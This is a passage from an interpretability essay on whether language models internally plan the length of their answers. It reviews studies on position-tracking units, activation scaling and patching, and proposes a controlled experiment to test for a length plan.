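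The same study also shows a model using a changed value. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. At one of these written states, they altered the model's hidden state so that it represented a different state from the one in the text. The model applied the next move to the substituted state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When the next move was different, the result changed accordingly, so the researchers had not simply inserted a particular answer.

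The equivalent for length would be a model that changes the content of its answer to fit a new length estimate. A model could delay the end-of-sequence token without using an estimate in this way.

### Units that track length in summaries

In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon and colleagues found individual numbers in the hidden layers that affect the length of summaries. They asked models from the Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to shorten a sentence by deleting the less important tokens. One version of the prompt set no length, a second stated how many tokens to delete, and a third, called priming, also gave the length of the original sentence and the number of tokens to keep.

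For each generated token, the researchers saved the outputs of several parts of the model. They then trained a small neural network to use these outputs to predict the token's position in the response. The attention output of the second layer worked best, with an $R^2$ between 0.94 and 0.99 in 26 of 27 combinations of model and prompt.

The network predicts the current position, although Moon and colleagues describe this as a representation of output length. If one summary will end after 8 tokens and another after 20, the correct prediction at the fifth token is 5 for both. The high scores therefore show that the model tracks how much it has written, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line, but not that it has an intended total length.

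The researchers next looked for single units (individual numbers in the second layer's attention output) that predict the position. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 5,120 of them, the best unit reached an $R^2$ of only 0.11 with no length in the prompt and 0.14 when the prompt stated how many tokens to delete. With priming, a different unit did best, at 0.38. The researchers say that length-related units become more active with specific prompts, but $R^2$ measures how well a unit's value predicts the position, not how large the value is. Across the 30 best units, the average $R^2$ rose only from 0.06 to 0.08. After fine-tuning on the summarisation task, the best units reached about 0.4 with every prompt, including the one that set no length.

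It makes sense that position becomes clearer when the model has to meet a target, because it then has to compare its position with that target. The countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct make this kind of comparison, using a target stored in the prompt.

### What scaling these units does to the summary

Moon and colleagues tested whether the units affect length by multiplying them by a fixed factor at every generated token. With priming, factors of 5 or 10 made Llama-2-13B-Chat's summaries shorter, while negative factors generally made them longer. With the other two prompts, positive factors did not shorten the summaries.

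In one example, the model normally summarised a 22-word sentence about a football player in seven words. Multiplying the ten best units by 10 gave "Armenian midfielder may miss Russia against match", which has the same seven words as the normal summary but in an ungrammatical order. Multiplying them by −5 gave ten words. Multiplying them by −10 gave 19, and the model added the later part of the original sentence almost unchanged.

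The direction of the effect also suggests the units track position. If a unit's value grows as the summary gets longer, multiplying it by 10 makes the model stop earlier, as if it had already written a lot. If the value represented the intended total, the same change should make the summary longer. This argument assumes that the units' values grow with the quantity they represent, which the paper doesn't report. Comparing the units at the same position in summaries that end at different lengths could settle this.

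When the researchers scaled the units that predicted position worst, length hardly changed. The steering experiment on maths answers lacks this useful control. But the comparison is fair only if those units normally have values about as large as those of the units that predicted position best, since multiplying a number close to zero by 10 changes it very little.

The evidence that scaling preserves content is mixed. With priming, the summaries became more similar to reference summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, but part of this improvement probably comes from length, because a summary of the right length tends to overlap more. Human raters scored 100 summaries from 1 to 5. Scaling by a factor of 10 lowered the average informativeness score slightly, from 3.70 to 3.63 without fine-tuning and from 3.31 to 3.19 with it. However, the raters scored only conciseness and informativeness,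 so broken grammar might not have lowered the scores much.

Strong scaling can destroy the text. A factor of −10, which should lengthen a summary, turned one into "S." and another into "AssBlewUpNatGasPipEgy." The method also failed to control length effectively in models with grouped-query attention unless the researchers fine-tuned them first. Most of the newer models in the study use this more efficient design, in which several attention heads share keys and values. In the models where scaling worked, the same units also affected length in translation and story writing.

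The researchers found that scaling the units only at the first generated token had no useful effect. This result doesn't rule out a plan made at the start, because the units may encode position. If they do, the model computes them anew at each token, and changing the first value wouldn't be expected to matter later.

### A network that does use its count

Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, ran almost exactly the missing test on a much simpler system. He trained small recurrent networks to copy a sequence a given number of times and then emit an end-of-sequence token. These networks process a sequence one item at a time and keep everything they remember in a single hidden state.

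The hidden state contained the number of tokens left to copy, in a form that didn't depend on how many copies the instruction requested. At the boundary between two copies, Dräger changed this state to the one that normally occurs when one fewer copy remains. In 94.4% of new sequences, the network then stopped exactly one copy earlier and reproduced the shortened output correctly.

This shows what clear evidence for a length plan could look like, although here the instruction sets the length. The test is also easier in a recurrent network, which can keep the count only in its hidden state. A transformer can attend to the prompt, and often to what it has written, so it may correct or ignore a change at one position.

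One experiment on reasoning suggests that such corrections can be nearly complete. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) replaced the hidden state just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a possible answer in its reasoning. The model mentioned the inserted answer next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, hardly more than the 0.3% without intervention. The researchers ran this exploratory test after their planned experiment failed a validity check. Still, it shows why a test of length should measure where the answer ends rather than whether the next few tokens change.

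### The decisive experiment

To test for a length plan, researchers first need a direction that represents length and not the kind of question. They could get one from matched pairs of prompts, such as the requests for the months and the seasons. At each layer, they would take the model's state at the end of the prompt with the longer answer and subtract its state at the end of the prompt with the shorter answer. Averaging these differences over many pairs would give a direction for that layer. This average may be a better choice than a probe's weights. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, average-difference directions from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for directions from a regression.

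The researchers would then take new prompts and transfer only the part of the hidden state that lies along this direction. If $h_A$ is the prompt-end state for a short answer, $h_B$ the one for a long answer and $d$ the direction scaled to length 1, the changed state is

$$h_A' = h_A + d\,\big(d \cdot (h_B - h_A)\big)$$

This keeps the change at a natural size, which avoids the problem with oversized steering vectors. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used a similar method to study how models choose between software tools. It compared transferring the whole difference between two requests, only the part along the steering direction, only the rest, and a random part of the same length.

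Researchers testing whether a model uses its length estimate should change the hidden state in all layers. Shih and colleagues found that replacing it in a single layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it in that layer and all later ones, so a single-layer test could easily miss a real effect.

The changed and unchanged runs should start with the same ten or so tokens. The changed state can then affect the rest of the response only if the model attends back to it while writing, which is how the model would have to use a length plan stored there. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), the study of Llama's countdown heads, took a similar precaution when it patched target lengths.

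The test prompts should allow both shorter and longer answers, so a request to explain why the oceans matter would work better than a request to list the seasons. Readers who don't know which answers come from runs with a changed length estimate could judge whether each answer is complete, and maths problems could show whether the change reduces accuracy.

Three kinds of direction would serve as controls, all applied at the same size:

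- **Random directions** would show how much any change of this size affects length.
- **Topic directions**, from pairs of prompts on different subjects with equally long answers, would show whether the effect is specific to length. Random directions aren't enough for this. In the Qwen model that Shih and colleagues steered, a random direction achieved 18% of the reference effect, but three directions related to the task or to another task achieved 61% to 67%, more than the intended one.
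- **The direction that most affects the score of the end-of-sequence token** would show whether the length direction merely makes stopping more or less likely.

The experiment would not need to be very large. If answers varied in length as much as Llama's maths solutions, 500 prompts, each answered once with the estimate changed and once without, would be enough to detect an average difference of about 8 tokens with 80% probability. If the change raised the estimate by 50 tokens, researchers could detect an effect even if answers grew by only a sixth as much.

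| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the length direction changes the length, by about the expected amount, and the answers remain complete | The model uses a length plan stored at the end of the prompt |
| The length changes as expected, but answers break off or continue with padding | The model uses the estimate to decide when to stop, but not to choose what to include |
| The length changes only if the model can choose its own opening | The state affects the first tokens, which then lead to a longer or shorter answer |
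| Topic directions have a similar effect, or the answer changes subject | The direction represents the kind of question rather than length |
| Random directions have a similar effect | The intervention disrupts the model in general |
| The length stays the same | The model doesn't use this estimate, or it can get the information elsewhere |

The last result would need further tests. Researchers could apply the change at every token of the prompt, because most models in the rhyme experiments relied on the first line's rhyme word rather than the newline. If that also had no effect, they might still have chosen a poor direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers more correct. A probe could read correctness from the hidden states, but adding these directions did not change the output in the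 intended way.

Deleting the direction would not settle the question either, because the hidden states may contain the same information in other directions. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the directions that probes used to read things like the nesting depth of brackets in small models, and a new probe could recover the information as accurately as before. To test whether the models needed the information, Jiang had to keep removing directions until no linear probe could find it. Two pretrained models then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when he removed the same number of random directions.

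This method is hard to apply to length because topic, difficulty and format all help predict it. Removing everything a probe could use to estimate length would also remove much of what the model needs to answer the question. We would then expect a large change in the answer even if the model had never used a length estimate.
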